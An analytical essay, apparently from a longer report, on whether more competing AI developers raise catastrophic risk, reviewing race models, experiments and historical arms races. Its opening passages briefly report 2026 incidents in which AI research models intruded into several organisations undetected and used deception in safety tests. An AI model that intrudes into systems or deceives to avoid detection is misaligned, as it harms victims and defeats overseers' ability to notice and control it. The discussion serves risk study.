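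A rival's tests are useful because a developer may design its own tests around the problems it already knows about. But the exercise was small and voluntary, and it covered models that had already been released. To find a dangerous fault before release, a rival would need access to unreleased models, which developers have good commercial and security reasons to refuse.

The events of July 2026 are a better example of one developer's experience helping another. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the problem until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. A single project would have had no rival to learn from and might have kept such an incident secret, although Hugging Face had noticed the attack on its own systems and would probably have reported it anyway.

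### One bad project or one good one

In the online discussion of Forethought's note, a reader and one of the researchers disagreed about which of these effects matters more. The reader compared each project to a draw from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned systems. Since a single misaligned system could be catastrophic, the reader wanted as few draws as possible, with careful inspection of each. The researcher answered that one good project might prevent a catastrophe, just as one bad project might cause one. A responsible developer could share an alignment method, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to misaligned systems, or show that safe development is commercially viable.

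The reader thought these achievements would have a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe. But sharing an alignment method gives competitors valuable knowledge, and the reader saw little sign that companies would do so. The researcher thought strong evidence of misalignment would change how every project behaves, and that such evidence would be less likely to appear if only one of the top five developers, picked at random, remained.

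A good project might also help by building an aligned system that protects people from a misaligned one. The reader doubted this because attack may be much easier than defence. People are easy to kill or extort, and an aligned system that arrives three months before a misaligned one may not have had time to make the world safer. Bergal's AI Impacts essay on a vulnerable world describes a similar scenario, in which somebody builds safe AGI first but it cannot protect against the unsafe systems that follow.

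Suppose that each developer again has a 5% chance of building a misaligned system, and that every misaligned system causes a disaster unless aligned systems stop it. A single project has no aligned rival to stop it, so the risk of disaster is 5%. Five developers would produce five times as many misaligned systems on average, so they are safer than one only if aligned systems stop more than about four in five of the misaligned systems. This threshold is nearly the same if half the risk has a shared cause, because that half is just as large for a single project.

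The defences that intruding models met in 2026 were much weaker than this. Hugging Face stopped its intruders, and the deception in AISI's tests failed after somebody noticed malicious code. But Anthropic's models entered three organisations, and neither of the two that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had detected the intrusion. These cases show that a defender may not notice an attack, but they are too few to give a reliable estimate of how often defences work, and the defenders were ordinary organisations rather than aligned frontier systems on guard.

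The same incidents also support the researcher's view that, at current capabilities and for the next few years, the benefit of one good project outweighs the harm of one bad one. No bad project spoiled the outcome. The damage was limited, the victims could recover, and the disclosures led at least one other developer and a contractor to correct dangerous practices. But the researcher also thought the balance could easily reverse once AI was superhuman and powerful enough to design weapons that could end the world.

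By then, more developers may also be able to build such a system, and the more there are, the better the defence would have to be. To match the safety of a single project, the aligned systems would have to stop about nine in ten misaligned ones if there were ten developers, and 29 in 30 if there were thirty.

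## How the number of competitors affects speed and safety

In the calculations so far, each developer had a fixed chance of building a misaligned system, but competition may change that chance. In several formal models of this effect, developers choose between speed and safety, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own. Risk rises with the number of competitors in most of these models but falls in some, and a single assumption often explains the difference.

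### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the earliest models, in which n developers race to build the first very powerful AI. Each developer has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

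The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a developer's score, while skill can add up to µ. Cutting corners rarely decides the race when µ is 6, but it can almost entirely determine who wins when µ is well below 1.

A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the developer doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

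The simplest case is one where nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All developers then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each victory it takes from a rival is worth se, because the outcome is safe with probability s and winning is then better than losing by e. The cost is that when it would have won anyway, with probability 1/n, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the cost balance when se/µ = 1/n, so the equilibrium level of safety is

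s = µ/(en)

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With µ and e both equal to 1, it is 50% for two developers and 80% for five. Since e and n appear only as a product, ten developers with an enmity of 0.5 run the same risk as five with an enmity of 1. In this case, making rivals less hostile reduces the danger as effectively as having fewer of them.

Only the winner can cause a disaster in this model, so adding developers increases the risk only because developers take less care. In the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, each extra developer added another chance of failure.

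#### What more information changes

Armstrong and colleagues also solve two cases in which developers know more. If each developer knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so the weakest developers take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable developer always wins. Its safety level is Δ/e, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second. It gives up only enough safety that the runner-up would not find overtaking it worth the risk.

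The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give when enmity is 0.5.

| What developers know | µ = 1, two developers | µ = 1, five developers | µ = 6, two developers | µ = 6, five developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Extra developers reduce the risk in one case, where each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With k = en − e + 1, the chance of disaster when µ is larger than k is

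(k/µ)^n / (n + 1)

Only developers with low capability take risks in this case, and the best developer is less likely to have low capability when there are more developers. When everyone's capability is public, an extra developer makes things worse because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The average lead with n developers is µ/(n + 1). If µ is 6, the lead falls from 2 with two developers to 1 with five.

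More information usually increases the risk, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A developer that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when cutting corners would help it win. The table shows an exception at µ = 1, where public information is safer than private information because a developer that knows it has a comfortable lead has no need to cut corners.

AI developers publish test scores for the models they release, so for those models the public case is probably the closest to reality. In that case, more developers always add risk. But the theoretical model leaves out much of what happens in a real race. In it, each developer chooses once, and the first success ends the contest. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that developers in such a static model can't observe a rival slowing down and respond.

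### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more safety puts a developer in a worse position in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a developer's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe ("doom" in the paper).

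One comparison is between industries that have the same total resources, such as chips and engineers, but divide them among different numbers of developers. Six developers put a larger share of those resources into speed than three do. With six, AGI arrives earlier and is more likely to end in doom. Splitting up an industry can therefore increase risk even if it brings in no new money or talent.

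#### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that developers expect to benefit from AGI when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they keep racing even though AGI's expected value to them is negative.

A simpler example, with invented figures, shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI brings a 20% chance of doom, being first is worth $100 billion, and doom would cost each developer $100 billion. For each of N equal developers, the arrival of AGI is worth, in billions of dollars,

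0.8 × 100/N − 0.2 × 100

Each developer's expected payoff is +$20 billion with two developers, zero with four and −$4 billion with five. Only one developer can win the prize, so each one's expected share shrinks as N grows, but each would bear the full loss from a catastrophe. The five would be better off if none of them built AGI. But a developer that dropped out would still face the 20% risk from the other four, with no chance of the prize. Its expected loss would rise from $4 billion to $20 billion, so all five keep competing.

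Dziuda gives the same reason in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it competed, so it may as well compete and hope to win. The economists think this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions of dollars in it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

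*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model, based on the timing of investments. It uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which companies rush to deploy AGI at an expected loss.

Nobody knows whether the AI industry is above or below the critical size, because that size depends on the chance of doom and the value of the prize. In the invented example, lowering the chance of doom from 20% to 10% would raise the critical size from four developers to nine.

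#### Why extra resources can help or harm

In this model, giving every developer more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer below the critical size and more dangerous above it.

The likely reason is that a developer's response to faster rivals depends on the expected value of AGI. If that value is positive, faster rivals bring forward an event from which the developer also expects to gain, so it has less need to win at once and can put some of its new resources into safety. If the value is negative, the developer expects to lose from AGI unless it builds AGI first, so faster rivals make winning more urgent and it puts more into speed.

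Limits on computing power are therefore a less reliable safety measure than they seem. When there are few developers, a limit could take away resources they would have spent partly on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The economists also see merit in a cautious public project, which could encourage private developers to slow down. In their model, one developer that convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach should have the same effect on its rivals.

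### How much computing power to put into research

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of each extra competitor. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and customers use the rest.

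Going faster shortens the takeoff but leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. Gan measures this trade-off by V, the value of a month, which is the hazard that one more month of delay would remove. At a V of 8% a month, an extra month lowers the total hazard over the takeoff by 0.08. In the main version of the model, V rises with the research share, so the faster developers go, the more safety they would gain from another month.

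#### Deriving the racing condition

If one of N equally fast developers chooses to finish slightly earlier, it adds V to the hazard of its own work for each month it saves. Gan assumes that each developer's work accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the danger to everyone rises by V/N.

The developer has two reasons to speed up. It receives its profits earlier, which is worth r a month, where r is its monthly discount rate. It also has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against any one rival by e^κ, where e is about 2.718 and κ measures how much arriving early matters. If it starts with a 1/N chance of winning, a small head start raises that chance by κ(N − 1)/N² for each month. Multiplying this by the value of the prize and dividing by everything the developer expects to have at the end gives κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the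 prize as a share of the total value at stake for all developers.

The developer stops speeding up when the danger equals the gains:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing condition:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A common rule that sets one research share for all developers would instead maximise their joint profits. The rule includes all the hazard but not the prize, because some developer will win the prize at any speed. Its condition is V = r.

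In the main example there are three developers, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 7.5% a month and π is one half. The right-hand side of the racing condition is therefore 0.75% plus 7.5%, or 8.25% a month. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much hazard as the common rule requires.

#### Two, three and four developers

Adding a developer raises both terms of the racing condition, Nr and (N − 1)π. Nr rises because each developer accounts for a smaller part of the hazard. The prize, π, falls because it is a smaller share of the total value, but (N − 1)π still rises because there are more rivals to take the prize from.

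| Arrangement | Hazard a month of delay must remove | Share of computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing developers | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing developers | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Adding a fifth developer changes nothing further, because four already spend everything on research apart from the 5% for safety. Going from one developer to two raises the risk by far the most, from 6% to 53%, because the racing condition reduces to V = r when there is only one developer.

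These figures are illustrative and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe, the 18-month takeoff and the three developers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three developers would spend half their computing power on research. The 75% risk with three developers is therefore an assumption, and Gan uses the model to calculate how that risk changes when the number of developers or the rules change.

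Gan also reports a version that starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe. The common rule lowers this to about 4%, so coordination still helps a great deal, but the reduction shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The method doesn't work if the starting chance is below about 12% or the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes developers choose the assumed speed.

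Competition for the prize and developers' failure to count the full hazard of their own research reinforce each other. Without the competition, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. If the competition remains but each developer counts the full hazard of its research, the chance is 33%. Developers respond to a requirement for more safety work by going faster, which offsets some of the benefit. If all three had to use 25% of their computing power for safety, they would use the other 75% for research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

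#### If each developer brings its own hazard

The assumption that each of N developers accounts for 1/N of the hazard isolates the effect of rivalry, but it is an odd description of the world because it implies that the first three developers' work becomes less dangerous when a fourth joins.

Gan therefore also tries a fixed hazard for each developer. The hazard that a month of delay must remove is then highest with three developers, at about 8.3%, and falls to about 8% with four and 7.5% with five. Each developer can therefore spend a smaller share on research as others join. Total risk still rises with each added developer in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five, because the extra developers bring more hazard than the slower pace removes.

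#### Publishing every discovery

Gan finds that complete openness would slow the race as much as a common rule would. If every developer published each discovery about capabilities immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier. None could get ahead, so research would no longer improve anyone's chance of winning the prize. Each developer's research would also move the whole industry forward, but only 1/N as much as if all N developers had increased their research together. The danger it added and the time it saved would shrink in the same proportion, leaving V = r for any number of developers.

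Real publication falls well short of this because developers publish late and keep some research private. Either practice restores part of the competition. At Gan's value of κ, even a three-month head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.25. Foreign rivals outside the arrangement would also get the discoveries.

The model also leaves out misuse of the published discoveries. It treats catastrophe as a loss of control during development, so it can't show whether a slower race would be worth the extra misuse.

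#### When only one developer holds back

If one of the three developers cut its research share from 50% to the 0.06% that the common rule sets, its rivals would cut theirs only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. A smaller cut also reduces the risk less when only one developer makes it. If one developer cut its share to 10%, the risk would fall to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did.

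When developers start out equally fast, rivals respond to one developer's small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of developers. That threshold is 3 for three developers, 8 for four and 15 for five, and below it rivals speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about how rivals would respond to a credible commitment, but on Gan's account the response becomes less favourable as the number of developers grows.

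### Models in which competitors add less risk

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone more careful. In the model, each developer chooses how many restrictions to put on its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the least restricted technology, so this is a weakest-link problem.

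A developer that is more careful than its rivals becomes less competitive without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same level of caution, even if they value winning differently. Complete recklessness is always one possible equilibrium. Whether a safer level can last depends on the developer that most wants to win, because it gains the most from being slightly less careful than the others.

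That developer's gain is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two developers, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The gain shrinks because a slight advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more competitors. The harm the developer would suffer from a catastrophe shrinks much less.

The result holds only if winning is worth little compared with the loss from a catastrophe. Let w be the value of winning divided by that loss. In Polborn's full condition, the pressure to be reckless is proportional to

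(N − 1)w / (N(N + w))

If w is 0.5, the pressure is greatest with two developers. If w is 3, it is slightly greater with three developers than with two, then falls as the number increases further.

The same expression appears in Gan's model when each developer has a fixed hazard, so the pressure to race there also peaks at three developers. Gan's main version multiplies the expression by N, and the result rises with every new competitor. The two models therefore treat the contest in much the same way but differ in how much danger a single developer can add. In Polborn's model, one developer that goes further than the rest raises the risk as much as if all had done so, and it has to take that into account, whereas in Gan's main version it controls only one Nth of the total risk.

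Polborn's assumption fits a danger that comes from the single most advanced or least restricted system. It fits less well if each developer can independently build a misaligned system, because an extra developer then adds another chance of failure even if everyone is a little more careful. Polborn also assumes that applying restrictions uses no resources. In the later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, safety does use resources, and more competitors increase the risk.

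#### Few developers may enter

All these models take the number of developers as given. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, ask who would enter the race in the first place. In their model everybody pays for research but only the winner gets the prize, which has a value of 1. If two teams invest x₁ and x₂, the first wins with probability

a × x₁/(b + x₁ + x₂)

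where a is the best chance its technology allows and b measures how hard the problem is. Each team tries to make its chance of winning as high as possible without expecting a loss. If a unit of research costs c, total investment can rise until it reaches a/c − b, which they call the team's competition coefficient. Beyond that point, the team would lose money.

The team with the highest coefficient invests up to its own limit, which is above every other team's limit, so the others invest nothing. For example, suppose two teams both have c = 0.001 and b = 100, but a is 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Their limits are 400 and 300. Once the first has invested 400, each unit the second adds would cost 0.001 and return at most 0.0008.

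Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of serious competitors is unlikely ever to be very large, and in 2018 they put it at about half a dozen. This was a reasonable guess for developers at the frontier, but much too low for all developers of language models. A strict winner-takes-all contest is a poor description of this market, because a developer can do well financially with a model that isn't the best.

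The prediction also depends on the leader's goal. A leader that tries to maximise profit, rather than to win whatever the expense, invests less and may leave room for a second team to compete. So when several developers are near the frontier, the leader may be spending less than it could.

#### Waiting to learn from a rival

Competition can also make a developer wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two companies that can release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. The system may be unsafe, in which case releasing it harms society and the company pays for only part of the damage. Releasing first wins a larger market share and reveals whether the system is safe. Because the companies use similar technology, each learns something about its own system from the other's release.

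Each company may therefore release too early to avoid losing customers, or hold back in the hope that the other will take the risk. Choi and colleagues compare these outcomes with those that would maximise the two companies' combined earnings. When the risk that a system is unsafe is fairly low, competition leads them to release too early. When the risk is higher, too few of them release. When it is very high, neither releases, whether or not they compete.

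When competitors use similar technology, each can learn more from the other's experience, which favours waiting. But similarity also makes it more likely that if one system is safe, the other is too, and being first is most valuable when the rival would otherwise have a safe product to sell. Overall, the more similar the technologies, the more likely a race to the bottom becomes.

Sometimes two companies race only because each expects the other to. In those cases, racing and waiting can both be stable outcomes, and Choi and colleagues describe the race as driven by a fear of missing out.

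The incentive to wait offers little protection against the worst dangers. In the model, a company can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, so the cautious company benefits from the other's mistake. This fits a faulty product better than a system that escapes control. The model also includes only two companies. A third would give the others another release to learn from, but it would also be another rival that might not wait.

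### Race games with people and language models

Two experiments from 2026 tested how players behave in a simplified race. In the first, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played in pairs and repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an Unsafe choice by one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

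Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices the player had made, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe in the 90% group, the most dangerous one, they could expect about 7 each. But even in that group, players had a strong reason to get slightly ahead, because a single Unsafe choice against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected 99 points.

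Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their separately measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. After a rival had chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high as otherwise. People whose first choice was Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

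The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After two Safe choices, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this difference was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of a lead disappeared or reversed. The researchers found all these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

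The experiment always had two competitors, so it provides little evidence about the effect of their number. It also left out the harm to others that is central to the formal models. An Unsafe choice could ruin only the player who made it, whereas a misaligned system could harm everyone. People might be more careful if their choices endangered others, or less careful if others shared the harm.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game in pairs and a version of it in groups of three to five. The frequency of Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with group size. Each model had its own pattern, which could also change with the personality the researchers told it to adopt.

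The models may not have understood the game. In separate tests, they could recall the rules well but still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate the payoffs. Some changed their later choices when the researchers renamed the possible answers without changing the rules.

Payoffs also varied with group size. If everyone chose Safe, each player earned 1 point a round in a pair and a third of a point in a group of three, but lost 0.2 points in a group of five. An increase in Unsafe choices could therefore have come from the lower payoff for choosing Safe, even if the number of rivals itself had no effect on the models' choices. Pham and colleagues describe the group results as exploratory and do not claim to have measured the effect of adding one more player.

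## What developers know about one another

Unlike the players in these race games, AI developers mostly can't see what a rival has just chosen. A developer that guards its models and methods well also hides how far it has got, how carefully it tests and whether it is keeping its promises.

A developer that has quietly paused for six months to work on safety may look from outside like one preparing a surprise release, and its rivals may speed up to meet a threat that doesn't exist. To convince them, it would have to show them enough of its computing logs, research plans or unreleased models. These are among the things a thief most wants, and showing too much would give away its secrets.

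### A race with unknown, private or public capabilities

Rivals may not behave better when they know more about each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states building a dangerous military technology, though the two could equally be AI developers. The model generalises the one by Armstrong and colleagues. It has the same payoffs, the same range of capabilities, from 0 to µ, and the same choice of a safety level, s, but enmity is now written η. A side's performance, k, is its capability minus s.

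The new element is luck, because the better performer no longer always wins. The first side wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the winner is a matter of chance. The larger m is, the more surely a small lead in performance wins.

Two rivals that know they are equal are in a dangerous position. Each has a 50% chance of winning. If one lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and each victory it takes from the other is worth sη. The cost is that in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. Gain and cost balance when

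s = 2/(ηm)

or at 1, if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows what the model's equations give for an enmity of 0.9. In the last column, one side has a known lead of 1, which is as much as its rival could gain by abandoning all precautions.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a performance lead of 0.2 wins | Disaster risk, equal rivals | Disaster risk, one side ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
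| 3 | 65% | 26% | 9% |
| 5 | 73% | 56% | 10% |
| 10 | 88% | 78% | 9% |

Knowing a rival's capability lowers the risk when the two sides are far apart in capability and raises it when they are close. If each side knows only its own capability, the danger comes mostly from weak developers, which skimp on safety because they assume they are behind. Averaged over all possible pairs of rivals, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. In the main numerical example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer at an m of about 6. A race in which neither side knows even its own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each side knows only its own.

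Nobody can measure m directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in the early stages of research, when success depends a good deal on luck, and high near the end of the race or when competitors are improving a technology they already understand. Frontier AI developers compete largely by scaling up the same methods, which suggests a fairly high m, so exact knowledge of a close rival could do harm. DeepSeek's success with far less computing power is a reason to estimate a lower m.

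The basic model probably understates the danger in AI, because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When both sides run risky tests, each benefits less from its own care, since the other's carelessness may still cause a disaster. If both contribute equally to overall safety and enmity is 0.9, the safety level falls by up to 45% when capabilities are unknown.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. President Eisenhower had given satellites a low priority until October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and showed publicly that it was slightly ahead. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but were publicly known to be far behind the nuclear powers, and they did not race. These cases fit the model, but they are too few to test it, and each has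 other explanations.

### Two races based on mistaken beliefs

Secrecy can also leave a competitor with a false picture of its rival. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and scientists who had fled to the United States feared that Germany would build the first atomic bomb. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the American government put speed ahead of safety partly because it was uncertain about German progress. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to allow more time for calculations and tests. The calculations showed that this was improbable, but some worry remained until the first test.

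The German army had decided by 1942 that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the German programme stayed small. The Americans found convincing evidence of this only in late 1944. Albert Einstein, who had signed a 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt of a German bomb, told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

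American secrecy didn't hide the existence of the atomic bomb project from everyone. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and he wrote to Stalin that the United States must be working on a bomb.

The "missile gap" began with a bluff in late 1957, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

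In the model, the bluff failed because the Soviet Union never proved its claim. The Americans believed they were behind but not that they had lost, and a competitor with private information takes the most risk in that position. AI developers have a similar reason to exaggerate, because they raise money by promising rapid progress, and their rivals hear those promises too.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the American missile build-up by credibly revealing its real capabilities. Their own figures give some reason to doubt this. The United States went from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 in 1965, so it built nearly all of them after it knew it was ahead. It had ordered some of them earlier, but its mistaken belief that it was behind still explains the start of the build-up better than its size.

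The Manhattan Project also continued after the fear that had started it was gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos when he learned that Germany had no bomb, but hardly anyone followed him, and the first test took place two months after Germany surrendered. The United States was still at war with Japan and had by then spent most of the money. In both races, the truth might have mattered much more if the governments had learned it before building large organisations and committing their budgets.

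### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader can also give a rival a reason not to race. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology in return for their promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stafford and Trager model a similar bargain between two competitors, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it.

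When the rewards of being first are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. In a simplified example with invented figures, winning is worth $100 billion to either side, and sharing the technology would be worth $20 billion to the laggard and cost the leader $10 billion in lost advantage. A laggard with a 30% chance of overtaking the leader would refuse the deal, because racing is worth $30 billion to it. If its chance were only 5%, the leader wouldn't offer the deal, because it would be paying $10 billion to avoid an expected loss of $5 billion. The bargain works only if the laggard's chance is between 10% and 20%.

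A far weaker laggard might drop out, which would make a bargain unnecessary. Whether it does depends partly on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, a laggard in a moderately hostile rivalry doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising related work, report that a larger gap can make the race more dangerous when hostility is high.

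A laggard that thought ahead would refuse payment to stay out of the race, because the leader would have no reason to keep paying once the laggard had fallen hopelessly behind. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. Stafford and Trager also find that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

The same feature is the bargain's main weakness, because the laggard remains a threat. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a vigorous debate about whether the nuclear arrangement has done more harm than good, in which critics object to sharing peaceful technology in return for restraint. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. AI is even harder to divide into safe and dangerous parts, because a method that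 improves a coding assistant may also improve a system that does AI research.

The model also has only two competitors. With ten developers, the leader would need a bargain with every laggard that might overtake it, and some would probably be too close behind the leader to accept. With each new bargain, the leader would also give its technology to another organisation that could leak it.

### Openness about code, safety, capabilities and goals

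Developers can also share information without asking for anything in return. In 2017, when most leading developers still published much of their research, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* examined the long-run effects of more openness. These effects depend on what developers are open about.

Openness about science and source code makes the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can work near the frontier. The leader may then be unable to pause. Bostrom gives the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead could take the six months and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to let a less careful developer overtake it. A close race creates the same problem when a safe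 system runs much more slowly than an unsafe one.

Gan's model gives the opposite result because, under complete and immediate openness, research no longer helps any developer get ahead. Bostrom's conclusion seems closer to the effect of partial openness, where developers would share enough to narrow the gaps between them while each could still gain from the last step.

The effect also depends on timing. Most of what a developer publishes long before the dangerous stage would have spread by then anyway, so early openness has little downside, and a developer could publish at first and stop later. But rivals cannot treat openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI if the developer is free to stop publishing.

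Bostrom considers openness about safety methods and risks clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may help more with safety than with capability, because developers can more easily deceive themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. However, it is hard to share safety work without revealing other useful information. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback came partly from research on making AI systems follow people's intentions, and it became one of the methods that made them commercially useful.

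Openness about capabilities gives governments and the public time to prepare, and it can direct money to safety research when the danger is real. But it may also intensify the race, as it does between close rivals in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

Openness about goals, plans and governance should usually reduce racing, because rivals that expect to share in a developer's success are less hostile to it. Bostrom suggests strengthening this effect with joint research ventures, pledges of collaboration and shareholdings in one another's companies. Publishing a goal reveals almost nothing about how to train a model, but goals are easy to announce and hard to check, so rivals have more reason to trust a shareholding than a statement.

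### Models that outsiders cannot see

Developers publish test results for the models they release, but their unreleased models may be better. Outsiders have no reliable way to measure the difference, though the known cases suggest that unreleased models are months ahead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level, and said it did not plan to release a model with that ability for several months. The incidents of 2026 involved a research model that Anthropic was using internally. These cases don't establish how large the lead is now, and it probably differs between developers.

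Developers can misjudge which of them is ahead because they hold back new models for different lengths of time. Suppose developer A's best public model is two months ahead of developer B's. If A waits six months to release a new model and B waits one, A is really seven months ahead. If the delays are reversed, B is three months ahead. Developers therefore have fairly good public information about their rivals' past capabilities, but information about present capabilities is mostly private.

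Laws in California and the European Union require developers to disclose some information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, which protects secrets but also keeps the information from rivals. The European Union requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets its computing threshold, or after they learn that it will, but its rules are aimed mainly at models offered on the European market. A government that receives such reports could warn the public or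 intervene, but it can't reassure a developer's competitors unless it shares some of what it learns.

### Facts that developers could share

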